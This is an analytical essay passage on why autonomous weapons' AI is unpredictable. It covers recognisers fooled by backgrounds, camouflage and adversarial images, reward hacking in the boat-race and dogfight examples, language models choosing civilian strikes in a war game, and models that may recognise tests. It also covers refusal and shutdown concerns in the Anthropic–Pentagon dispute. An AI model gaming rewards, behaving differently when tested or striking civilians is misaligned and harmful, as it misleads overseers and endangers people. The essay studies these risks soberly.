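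The vehicles themselves carry enough information for a network to identify them, since another group reached 97.2% accuracy using only the part of the image that showed the target. But training adjusts a network towards whatever reduces its errors on the training images, and here the background did that too. The standard test could not expose the problem because its images had the same backgrounds. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) points out that a network that has learned the background loses little accuracy on such a test. Larger networks, which have more connections, still relied on the background even after the researchers evened out one clue, the relative brightness of vehicle and ground.

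So a buyer could have had a recogniser that got near-perfect test results but would fail once the vehicles drove to another field. The buyer could not have seen this from the accuracy figure, and might not have thought to ask where the test images came from.

### High scores on unfamiliar objects

Neural networks do not reliably give low scores to unfamiliar images, so a weapon designed to hold fire when scores are low may still fire at something unlike anything in its training data. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed this problem in AlexNet, a well-known network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A search program repeatedly altered images, keeping the versions that scored higher. Some of the results looked like television static and others like abstract patterns, but AlexNet labelled them as familiar objects with scores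 of 99.6% or more.

Static rarely fooled the network. Its median score was about 22%, although it reached 99% in 45 categories. The patterned images had a median of 88%, similar to real photographs. Many contained a fragment of what they supposedly showed, such as orange on blue for a starfish or red stitching on white for a baseball. A network can tell a starfish from 999 other things by detecting features that the others lack, without checking that the rest of the starfish is present.

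The images came from a deliberate search for images that would fool a network that is now very old, and a drone is very unlikely to encounter such an image by chance. The study therefore shows that an object can score highly as a tank without looking like one, but it does not show how often ordinary unfamiliar objects get such scores.

A US Air Force experiment comes closer to military use. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described it in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, summarised by Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021). An experimental program searched for one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. It was then given data from another sensor, with a view from almost directly above, and had to find several missiles. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about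 25 percent of the time" but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

A general gave these rounded figures in a talk, without giving the number of trials. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result can't be attributed to the angle alone. It is also unclear whether the program's score averaged 90% or was high in 90% of cases. Either way, a rule such as "attack only above 80%" would have let many of the errors through, unless a separate check had flagged the data as unfamiliar.

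Simpson blamed the training data, and in Defense One, Cummings attributed failures of this kind to training sets with too much data from one vantage point and too little from others. According to the article, armies find this hard to fix because they may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little of any other kind, and because Russian or Chinese missiles are harder to photograph than pedestrians. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) likewise describes military training sets as often small and sensitive, with little variety in public sources. Ukraine's five million annotated frames are an exception, but they will help much more with vehicles that appear at that front than with the equipment of an army that nobody has filmed in battle.

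### How battlefield data go wrong

A recogniser can also fail on an ordinary object in ordinary surroundings because it receives bad data. Drawing on Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns*, Spazian and colleagues list the most common data problems as incomplete, low-quality or false data, and the mismatch between development and use discussed above.

Low-quality images in *AegisBench* mostly caused detectors to miss people, but simulated sun-glint on water also raised Faster R-CNN's false alarms from 33 to 655, nearly twentyfold. In a weapon, false alarms would be more dangerous than misses. If glare raised a munition's false-attack rate by the same factor, from 0.001 to about 0.02 per square kilometre, its chance of searching 50 square kilometres without a false attack would fall from 95% to about 37%.

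Failing to detect an object can also be dangerous if an army uses software to check for civilians before an attack. Vinaykumar and Kamasani stress that such misses give no warning. A detector that can no longer recognize people gives the same output as a working one over empty ground. In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, Holland Michel describes a similar case in which a reconnaissance drone wrongly reports that civilians are very unlikely to be in an area. The soldiers who act on the report have no way of knowing it is wrong, or no time to check.

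The effect of bad data also depends on the camera. With even the mildest simulated motion blur, of the kind a shaking drone produces, the three detectors found at most 11% of people in the large wilderness photographs. In the smaller, low-altitude pictures, they still found 33% to 48% with the most severe blur. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled the blur to the size of the picture, so it was several times longer relative to a person in the larger pictures. A blur test done with one camera may therefore be a poor guide to how the same recogniser performs with another.

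False data may come from an enemy or a fault. Popular Science gives the example of an autonomous scout that takes its position from a nearby phone mast, is fed wrong information and marks the wrong street as safe. The article also describes a real product demonstration from October 2020, in which an algorithm that supposedly distinguished military from civilian vehicles marked a tree and a person walking in a car park as identical targets.

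Holland Michel concludes from such problems that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways that nobody can anticipate, and he calls these failures "known unknowns". He argues that developers build and check a system on a limited sample of data, but a battlefield always varies more than the sample, so the system will encounter new cases and fail on some of them. Nobody can list those cases beforehand, because any case that someone listed could be added to the sample.

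The reasoning is sound, but it gives no failure rate. If an unknown trigger occurs on one flight in 1,000, an army that makes 5,000 flights is over 99% certain to encounter it, while the commander of a single flight faces a 0.1% risk. If it occurs once in ten million flights, both are very unlikely to encounter it. Popular Science gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes the heat of several clustered radiators for people, an error that testing might miss. More testing would find more such errors, but it can't show that none are left.

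### Camouflage, decoys and altered inputs

An enemy can look for the conditions in which a recogniser fails and then create them. This makes any failure rate from testing unreliable, because the rate holds only if conditions occur about as often in use as in the test.

Camouflage, the oldest method, affects learned recognisers more than one might expect. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues, also mostly at TNO, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle, none camouflaged. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The pictures were close-ups from the ground, and the vehicles generally remained clearly visible. The detector had difficulty mainly with identifying the type, because branches and nets broke up the outlines that distinguish one tracked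 vehicle from another.

Foliage lowered the score most, to 54.1. With multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering, the score was 75.4, which the team attributes to the vehicle's shape remaining largely intact. The camouflaged test set had only 303 pictures, so small differences mean little, but the 30-point fall with foliage is large. Consistent with this result, a Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective for large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

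A decoy supplies the features of a target where there is no target. Nguyen's fooling images suggest that a decoy might not need to look convincing to a person, as long as it has the features the network relies on. In Jacques's terms, decoys increase η, the number of false targets per square kilometre, in the places where the enemy wants the munitions to go. Decoys can also fool people, and have done so for as long as armies have used them.

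Researchers have also changed a network's output with alterations that people barely notice. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes experiments in which networks classified slightly altered pictures of school buses as ostriches, and of turtles as rifles. An enemy usually can't edit the picture inside a drone's computer, so an experiment with a real stop sign is more relevant. Researchers changed how the sign was lit, and an AI system read it as a speed limit. Someone could also corrupt the training data long before the weapon is used.

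Amoroso and colleagues wrote that no patches existed for these attacks, because they exploit inherent weaknesses of deep learning. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar on a small scale when they retrained handwritten-digit recognisers to reject the fooling images. Their search then produced new images that fooled the retrained networks, even after many rounds of retraining. Some images also fooled a second network with a different design, so keeping a recogniser's details secret gives only partial protection.

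A road sign in a laboratory's car park is easier to tamper with than a column of vehicles that a moving drone films from changing distances. None of these experiments measures how often such alterations would work in combat. Camouflage netting is probably the bigger problem for now, because it is cheap and already in use, and there is more direct evidence that it causes recognition failures.

### How much have newer models helped?

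Newer detectors score higher in good conditions, but they still lose accuracy when conditions change. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested RT-DETR and three successive generations of YOLO on increasingly degraded images and found a similar, steady decline in accuracy in all of them.

Pretraining on very large and varied image collections has not removed the problem either. The detectors in both TNO studies were pretrained this way and still lost 30 points or more in the worst conditions. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) finds that even large foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses, do worse on unfamiliar data, especially in specialised fields. The losses can be modest: in *REOBench* (2025), a test of such models on overhead imagery, SatMAE fell from 62.3 to an average of 56.8 mAP under a range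 of image faults such as haze and compression. But these faults are milder changes than a new altitude or a net over the target.

Training for a particular change has helped more. The table gives the best overall result each team reached without training its detector on real images of the new condition from the sensor in question.

| Test | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions | Changed conditions, after extra training |
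|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared vehicles, similar viewpoint (Eker and colleagues) | 63.3 mAP | 50.8 mAP | 62.4 mAP |
| Infrared vehicles, much lower flight (Eker and colleagues) | 63.3 mAP | 25.6 mAP | 41.6 mAP |
| Camouflaged military vehicles (Stein and colleagues) | 86.6 mAP | 56.8 mAP | 69.9 mAP |
| People at simulated dusk (Vinaykumar and Kamasani) | 89% found | 0% found | 19% found |

The extra training recovered nearly all of the loss in the mildest case but less than half in the others. Fang and colleagues report gains of 4 to 23% from adapting vehicle detectors to new regions, which is consistent with this.

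All of these remedies required the developers to know in advance what conditions the system would face. Eker's team had ordinary colour photographs from the new places and converted them into imitation infrared images. Stein's team used image-editing software to add foliage and nets to its training pictures. Vinaykumar and Kamasani darkened their training pictures. An army can prepare a system in the same way for dusk, netting or a known valley, but not for conditions it has not anticipated.

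Training a model to handle one condition can also worsen its performance in others. After training on dark pictures, RT-DETR found noticeably fewer people in 17 of 24 other conditions, while Faster R-CNN improved slightly on average. Success on simulated darkness also did not carry over to real darkness. After the training, YOLOv11 found 4 of the 759 people in the night photographs, up from 2.

### Are these errors alien to people?

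Amoroso and colleagues argue that a human operator would never mistake a bus for an ostrich because of such small changes. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that a recogniser's performance can drop rapidly after changes that a person would expect to be irrelevant, so AI weapons are likely to fail in unintuitive ways. If so, an officer can't foresee a weapon's errors by imagining what would confuse a soldier.

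Some measurements support this. Few people would guess that dust impairs detection so much more than equally hazy smoke, or that one detector would find nobody in a picture where another still finds nearly half the people. Perhaps the best example is that systems rely on the ground in radar images to identify vehicles, since a person asked to name a vehicle would look at the vehicle. But these studies did not test people on the same pictures, so the comparison with human errors rests largely on common sense.

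Most of the conditions that make a recogniser less accurate, such as darkness, dust, glare, blur and camouflage, also make it harder for people to see. An officer could therefore correctly expect it to do worse in them, but would be more likely to misjudge how much worse and how suddenly its performance would drop. Even Nguyen's fooling images often make some sense afterwards, when someone who knows the label was "baseball" sees the stitching.

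An error can also be strange but easy to anticipate. A detector might fail completely at dusk, when a person could still see, but a crew that knows this can measure the light and keep the drone on the ground. Human errors are familiar but not especially predictable. A commander knows that tired and frightened soldiers misidentify things, but not which soldier will do so on a given night.

The strangeness of these failures matters most when people decide what to test. Engineers can test only a limited number of conditions and choose those that seem relevant, so they will tend to miss changes that look irrelevant to a person but defeat the recogniser. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but field-tested only in temperate Europe. If its developers keep adjusting it until it does well there, it may get worse in the tropics without any test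 showing the decline.

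## What changes when a weapon plans, keeps learning or runs on a general-purpose AI model?

A recogniser only labels what a camera sees, and its developers usually stop training it before anyone flies it. Armies are also interested in software that plans a mission, keeps learning after testing ends, or does both using a general-purpose model like those behind chatbots. As far as outsiders can tell, little of this is in weapons yet. Any of it would make a weapon's next actions harder to predict from its past behaviour.

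### Planning towards a reward

Developers train a recogniser by giving it the right answers. Planning often has no list of right answers, because nobody knows the best way to fly through a given set of air defences. Developers can instead use reinforcement learning, in which they write a formula, called the reward, that gives points for outcomes. A network steers a simulated drone by taking in the drone's situation at each step and putting out an action. The training program then adjusts the connection strengths to make actions that led to many points more likely. Over a great many simulated flights, the network's behaviour moves towards whatever earns the highest expected total:

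expected total = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here r₁ is the number of points earned at the first step, and so on up to the last step, T. Training will not protect anything the developers care about but leave out of the reward or measure badly.

For example (with invented numbers), a simulated drone might earn 10 points for each enemy vehicle it destroys, lose 1 point for the time each inspection takes, and lose 50 points for attacking something its own camera has identified as civilian. Half of the objects it meets are enemy vehicles and half are civilian. If the drone inspects everything and attacks only enemy vehicles, it averages 4 points per object (0.5 × 10 − 1). If it attacks everything without inspecting, it averages 5, because the 50-point penalty never applies when the camera hasn't identified anything as civilian. Training therefore favours attacking without inspecting. The developers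 would see the score rise, but not that half of the objects the drone destroys are civilian.

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. They had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent steered the boat in circles in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, while the boat caught fire and crashed into other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

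Air-combat research has produced a milder case. In August 2020, in simulated dogfights organised by the US research agency DARPA, an agent from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. It relied heavily on close-range, head-on gun attacks, which US Air Force rules forbid in training because the aircraft might collide. The reward produced the wins Heron wanted, but in a simulation where collisions killed nobody, the agent had learned tactics that instructors teach pilots to avoid.

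Neither case shows how often rewards go wrong. Developers who notice a boat going in circles can rewrite the reward. They are less likely to notice a flaw that lets the system earn points through behavior that looks like success, because a test that uses the same scoring will also score the system highly.

Self-driving cars, which use neural networks to decide what to do next from patterns in traffic, provide evidence from real streets. In her paper on what these cars can teach weapon designers, Cummings sorted their 2023 crashes in California into four groups. Half involved possible false detections, in which a car braked for something that wasn't there and the driver behind hit it. Unexpected actions by other people led to 33%, missed detections to 10%, and planning mistakes to 7%. Designers had anticipated only missed detections and planning mistakes, so 83% of the crashes were of kinds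 that emerged on the road. These are shares of crashes, so they do not show how dangerous the cars were.

Cummings also treats the crashes that followed unexpected actions as planning problems. In her main example, a human driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car from the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her, and then moved to the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. Moving to the kerb is sensible after most collisions. The Cruise car's camera had detected her just before the impact, but the car had no sensor underneath, and its next plan did not take her into account.

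A planner's actions can be hard to foresee even when it does what its designers want. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (Wallach, 2016), a statement to diplomats at UN talks, mentioned the learning program that had just beaten the world's best Go player. Someone watching such a program can expect it to win without being able to guess its next move. Only the result matters in Go, but an armed drone's intermediate moves may be attacks, so its commander needs to foresee those as well.

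### Learning after the test

Continual learning means updating a model with new data after deployment. Developers can collect recordings, retrain the model and send out a new version. A weapon could also adjust its own connection strengths in the field.

In both cases, the army tested one set of connection strengths and uses another. Retraining usually lowers the average error, but it can move the remaining errors to different conditions. Suppose developers use pictures of fog to retrain the weapon that always failed in fog. It now works in fog but fails in snow, which is present in one use in 100, so its reliability is still 99%. A commander who keeps cancelling foggy flights gives up ten uses in 1,000 and prevents no failures. A real example is the drone detector that got worse in most other conditions after training on dark pictures.

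Wallach argued that each new task or strategy a system learns can change its behaviour, that nobody can retest a system that learns constantly, and that deploying one would be foolhardy. This argument is convincing for a weapon that changes during a mission, because nobody has tested the version that makes the attack. It is too strong for a weapon updated in batches, because an army can freeze each version and repeat the old tests on it, though this takes resources.

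The US military already does something similar with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. A March 2026 Pentagon memo warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), however, it is undisputed that deployed Claude models do not change. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace an old one, and the Pentagon and cloud providers evaluate each new model before approving it for operations. Repeating old tests will catch failures that testers already know to look for, but it would miss the failure in snow unless the tests included snow.

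Freezing a model doesn't make its performance predictable either, because the enemy and the seasons keep changing. A recogniser that worked in June may do badly in December even though its connection strengths are the same. An army therefore has to choose between keeping a version it knows well as it slowly goes out of date and switching to a newer one it knows less about.

An enemy can also influence what a weapon learns in the field. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* lists camouflage, deception and electronic warfare as ways to distort what a system observes and so create weaknesses in how it adapts.

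In a much simplified example, a weapon attacks tank-shaped objects under netting as long as more than half of those it has examined were real tanks. So far, 90 out of 100 were. The enemy puts out 80 netted decoys and lets the weapon identify them as fake. The share of real tanks falls to 90 in 180, and the weapon stops attacking tanks under nets. If its designers had made it adapt faster by counting only the last 20 objects, ten decoys in a row would have been enough. Real networks update in more complicated ways, but a system that learns quickly from a few recent examples is generally easier to mislead with a few false ones.

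The example also makes the optimistic assumption that the weapon receives confirmation of which objects were fake. After most strikes it would have only its own estimate of what it had hit, and learning from those estimates can reinforce its mistakes.

There is no public evidence that any weapon in service changes its own model during use, though an army that had one might well keep it secret. The Homeland Security Newswire article, which warns against such weapons, cites two reported drone attacks without a human operator in 2026 but acknowledges that neither drone was adapting to battlefield data. However, developers already retrain models, in some cases every few weeks, so it is already difficult to apply evidence about one version to the next.

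### Why a language model's decisions vary

A large language model is a network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and gives every candidate a raw number. The program divides these numbers by a setting called the temperature, turns the results into probabilities with the same softmax formula that image recognisers use, and draws one candidate at random. A higher temperature makes the choice more random. If the candidates are "wait", with a raw number of 2, and "strike", with a raw number of 1, the model picks "strike" 27% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 12% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, so does the chance of "strike".

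A model acting as an agent has tools for carrying out its plans and makes one decision after another, so a small chance of striking at each decision can become a large chance overall. If it faces this choice 14 times, with a 12% chance of striking each time, it has an 83% chance of striking at least once. Each decision also becomes part of the input for the next, so one unusual choice can change all the later ones.

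Developers can set the temperature to zero, which removes the random draw, but rounding differences in the hardware can still change the output when two options are almost equally likely. Even a model with no randomness might answer differently if an officer wrote "lorry" instead of "truck". Repeatability is therefore as poor a test of predictability for language models as for image recognisers.

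In October 2025, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute published *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, which compared how three language models choose targets. In each run, a single model played six fictional countries in an air conflict. On each of 14 turns, every country chose three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military targets, civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and "dual-use" targets such as ports and power stations. Because outputs vary, Drinkall ran each model 30 times, with ten runs set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

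| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Civilian strikes per run that had any |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 20 of 30 | 3.47 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | about 10 of 30 | 1.50 | about 4.5 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 5 of 30 | 0.90 | 5.4 |

The last column, which follows from the other two, is the most relevant to predictability. Gemini-2.5 made no civilian strikes in 25 of its 30 runs but more than five per run in the other five. Its average, which looks fairly safe, doesn't show this split. Someone who ran it five times would have had about a 40% chance of seeing no civilian strikes. The models differed much more in how often a run went wrong than in how badly it did.

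The region made no detectable difference to civilian strikes, but the models chose deadlier types of target as the crisis went on. Drinkall gave each type of civilian and dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths, based on past attacks. The average for the strikes that the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Some of this rise may come from the six countries reacting to one another and not from the model alone.

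Drinkall acknowledges that the study had no human players for comparison, and that the models may have been more aggressive because half the options on their list were strikes. The models were also ordinary commercial ones, now old, and they were playing a war game rather than controlling weapons. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current models, but they show how much outcomes can vary when the same model starts from much the same position.

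### Should generative AI control weapons?

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) called for a ban on using generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon. The ban would last until someone can model and predict the technology's "hallucinations", or made-up outputs.

Her 2026 paper on self-driving cars gives more detailed reasons. GPT-4 scored at best 53% on spatial reasoning tasks. She also wrote that generative AI could not reliably do mathematics, apply common sense to physical surroundings, or check whether it had carried out a task correctly.

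These examples are out of date. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. If her case rested on the models' weak reasoning and bad arithmetic, little of it would still hold.

But her condition for lifting the ban is that people can predict the errors, and better reasoning alone does not make them predictable. A model that is wrong once in 1,000 times is far more useful than one that is wrong once in ten, but its users may still be unable to tell which answer is wrong, and they will have fewer mistakes to learn from.

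Success in mathematics is also weaker evidence about weapons than it looks. A mathematician can check a proof before relying on it, and a failed attempt wastes only some computing time, but nobody can undo a strike. Models have become much better at checking their own work where a check exists, for example by running the code they have written, but a drone that destroys a lorry may never receive information about whether the lorry was carrying shells or flour. The most capable models also run in data centres, while a drone that has lost its radio link can use only what its own computer can run, which would probably be a much smaller model.

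Other parts of her argument are weaker. Cummings places generative AI in weapons at the extreme end of a scale of randomness, but developers can remove most of the randomness by lowering the model's temperature setting. In the 2026 paper, she also calls a general ban on AI in weapons impractical because smart-home devices and aircraft route planners use the same AI, and she recommends much more physical testing instead. But language models also have many civilian uses, so this reason seems to apply to them as much as to image recognisers.

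Her case holds up best as an argument against letting a language model make the final choice of target when nobody can check that choice in time. This is narrower than the ban she proposed. Her case is much weaker against a model that drafts a plan for staff officers who have a day to read it and do so.

Her remedy of better testing also faces a new difficulty. Developers have reported that some recent models show signs of recognising when they are in a test. A test predicts behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, the army could complete 10,000 clean runs and still not know how it behaves the rest of the time. This doesn't mean that such models behave worse in real operations, but ordinary tests can't rule it out. Testers would need an exercise that the model can't distinguish from a war, which is difficult to create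 when the model can read everything they send it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The reliability of these models became the subject of a public dispute in February 2026. US defence agencies were already using Anthropic's model Claude widely, for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. The Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War, wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

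Dario Amodei, who co-authored the boat-race experiment, is now Anthropic's chief executive. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American soldiers and civilians at risk. He added that, without proper oversight, nobody could rely on such weapons to exercise the critical judgment of trained troops, and that the guardrails they need do not exist yet.

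Amodei objects to using current models, not to autonomous weapons as such, which he thinks may prove critical for national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. In emails quoted in the court order, he told officials that the company based its limits on its understanding of how particular models behave, including their edge cases and failure modes. But his public statement gives neither a failure rate nor a level of reliability that would be good enough, so outsiders can't judge how far short the models fall or when the objection would no longer apply.

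Pentagon officials have given different replies. NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* quotes spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the Pentagon had no interest in using AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and only wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was more open about wanting autonomy. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he described having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, which a human operator might be unable to pick out by eye. He argued that an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would take place in space. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

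Michael's examples support autonomy well, because space contains few things to hit by mistake and there is little time for a person to decide. They are weaker evidence that a weapon needs a language model, since guns such as the Phalanx have defended ships against missiles for decades by following fixed rules.

Michael says Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, but he rejected this approach because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. His reason makes sense in a contract negotiation, but it is also a reason to doubt that the AI would be reliable in all those uses. Test results apply to conditions like those in the test, and permission for every lawful use also covers conditions that nobody has yet described.

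The Pentagon also argued from predictability that a commander needs to know a model will not refuse or stop in the middle of an operation. A small precedent came in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In missile defence, a refusal could lead to as many deaths as a mistaken attack. A federal appeals court accepted this concern in September 2026, when it voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* quotes the majority on the danger of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly". Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

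A month before that ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down a parallel designation as unlawful retaliation. Neither court had to decide whether language models are reliable enough for weapons, but in the California case the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had all accepted the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei is right about frontier models in general, the Pentagon will have the same reliability problem with those companies' models.

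## What can go wrong when many autonomous weapons operate at once?

An army may install the same target-recognition software in thousands of drones, which would then all share its weaknesses. The drones may also pass information to one another, and they will meet enemy weapons whose software nobody on their own side has seen. Testers can learn little about any of this by testing one weapon on its own.

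### One fault in a hundred weapons

In a common-mode failure, one fault or event disables many systems that seemed separate. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which had 13 backup generators, so if one had a mechanical breakdown, others could replace it. But they stood in low-lying areas behind 30-foot flood walls, and in 2011 a tsunami of more than 40 feet knocked out 12 of them.

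Suppose an army sends out 100 autonomous weapons, each with a 1% chance of failing on the mission. On average one will fail, but the chance that many fail together depends on how the failures are related. They might be independent. The weapons might all share one fault, so that either all of them fail or none do. Or the failures might be partly correlated, for instance if it snows on one mission in 20 and each weapon fails 20% of the time in snow and never otherwise.

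| | Independent failures | One fault shared by all | 20% failure rate in snow only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99% | 95% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 13 million | 1% | About 5% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 1% | Practically zero |

The fleet with the fully shared fault goes wrong least often, which makes it easy to trust. An army could fly 50 missions with it, or 5,000 flights, and still have a 61% chance of seeing no failures. The fleet with the partly shared fault is the most likely of the three to have ten or more failures, so many failures at once are a realistic prospect even if the weapons don't always fail together.

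Copies of a network give the same answer to the same picture, but 100 drones over 100 fields see different pictures. The number that fail together therefore depends on how widespread the cause of failure is. Snow can cover a whole front, and a bad software update can reach every drone overnight. An enemy who finds a netting pattern that defeats the recogniser will put it on every vehicle, and the 1% failure rate will no longer apply.

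Scharre argues that human variety protects an army against mass failures. People in the same situation may come to different conclusions, so thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) provides some support for this. It compared sixteen standard image-recognition networks with human observers and found that different networks tended to err on the same pictures more than different people did. An army that buys image-recognition networks from several suppliers may therefore get less protection than it expects.

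Language models also tend to err together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the forecasting errors of copies of the same model, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent forecasters that n copies are worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

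Here ρ is the correlation. Ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 100 copies to fewer than 1.5. Changing the supplier may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions.

These correlations probably exaggerate how much the models have in common. When something surprising happens, all sensible forecasters err in the same direction, however they were trained. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will seem to err together even if neither depends on the other. Soldiers can also fail together, since snow hides tanks from them too and they can all act on the same wrong map. Copies of a recogniser probably fail together more than people do, but these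 studies don't give a figure that an army could put into the table above.

### Accidents without a single cause

Engineers can repair a shared fault in every copy once they find it, but some accidents have no single fault to repair. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some such accidents are unavoidable over time in systems with two properties. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, which means there is so little slack that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

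His textbook case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag for other equipment covered the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but it stuck open and its indicator light failed too. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators discovered the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck relief valve after two hours and 20 minutes. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

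UNIDIR expects at least some autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled, or to form part of larger systems that are. Scharre counts the Patriot's shootdowns of two friendly aircraft in 2003 as normal accidents. Normal accident theory fits some weapons much better than others. A drone that flies to a car its pilot has chosen has few parts that could interact in unexpected ways. A network in which radars, drones and interceptors act on each other's data within seconds is much more like Perrow's reactor.

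Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley came to a more hopeful view in the 1980s. They studied organisations that ran dangerous, complicated systems with very few accidents, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which became known as high-reliability organisations. The researchers attributed the good records to constant practice, people checking one another's work, open reporting of mistakes, and a habit of letting whoever sees a danger act on it, so that even the most junior sailor on a carrier's deck can stop a landing.

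These views are hard to test against each other, because a follower of Perrow can say of any long safe record that the accident has not happened yet, and the other side can blame any accident on an organisation that wasn't reliable enough. But they give different advice. High-reliability researchers value backups, while Perrow warned that every safety device is one more part that can interact with the rest, and the relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island was a safety device.

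Perrow's theory implies that militaries should loosen the coupling between weapons, for example by putting a delay between one drone's report and another drone's attack. Where nobody can do that, they should give up the weapon. According to the high-reliability research, they should invest in crews who know the system well and report its near misses. Ukrainian drone units fly often enough to gain this experience, while an army at peace gets far less practice. Some of that experience goes out of date when developers retrain a model every few weeks.

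The hopeful view also applies less well when an accident involves two armies. Scharre points out that everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, whereas a weapon has an enemy trying to make it fail. A carrier's crew can train for years without learning how an opponent's software will respond to their own.

### When weapons copy one another

Burgess Laird wrote in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that autonomous weapons are expected to fight in swarms of hundreds or even thousands of small, cheap vehicles that coordinate their own movements. Designers often build a swarm by giving every drone the same simple rules for responding to its neighbours. The group's behaviour follows from these individual rules, sometimes in ways the designers did not plan.

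Suppose 100 drones fly over a hay baler, and each has an independent 1% chance of mistaking it for artillery. If each drone acts alone, there will be one wrong attack on average. Then the designers add a rule to concentrate fire, which makes each drone join any attack that a neighbour has started. There is a 63% chance that at least one drone makes the mistake, and if the links between neighbours connect the whole swarm, all 100 attack. The average rises from one wrong attack to 63, even though each drone is no more likely to mistake the baler for artillery itself.

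If the swarm instead attacks only when at least ten drones have separately identified the object as artillery, the chance of a wrong attack falls to about one in 13 million. That figure holds only if the drones' errors are independent. If they all share the same fault, the chance is 1% again, the same as for a single drone.

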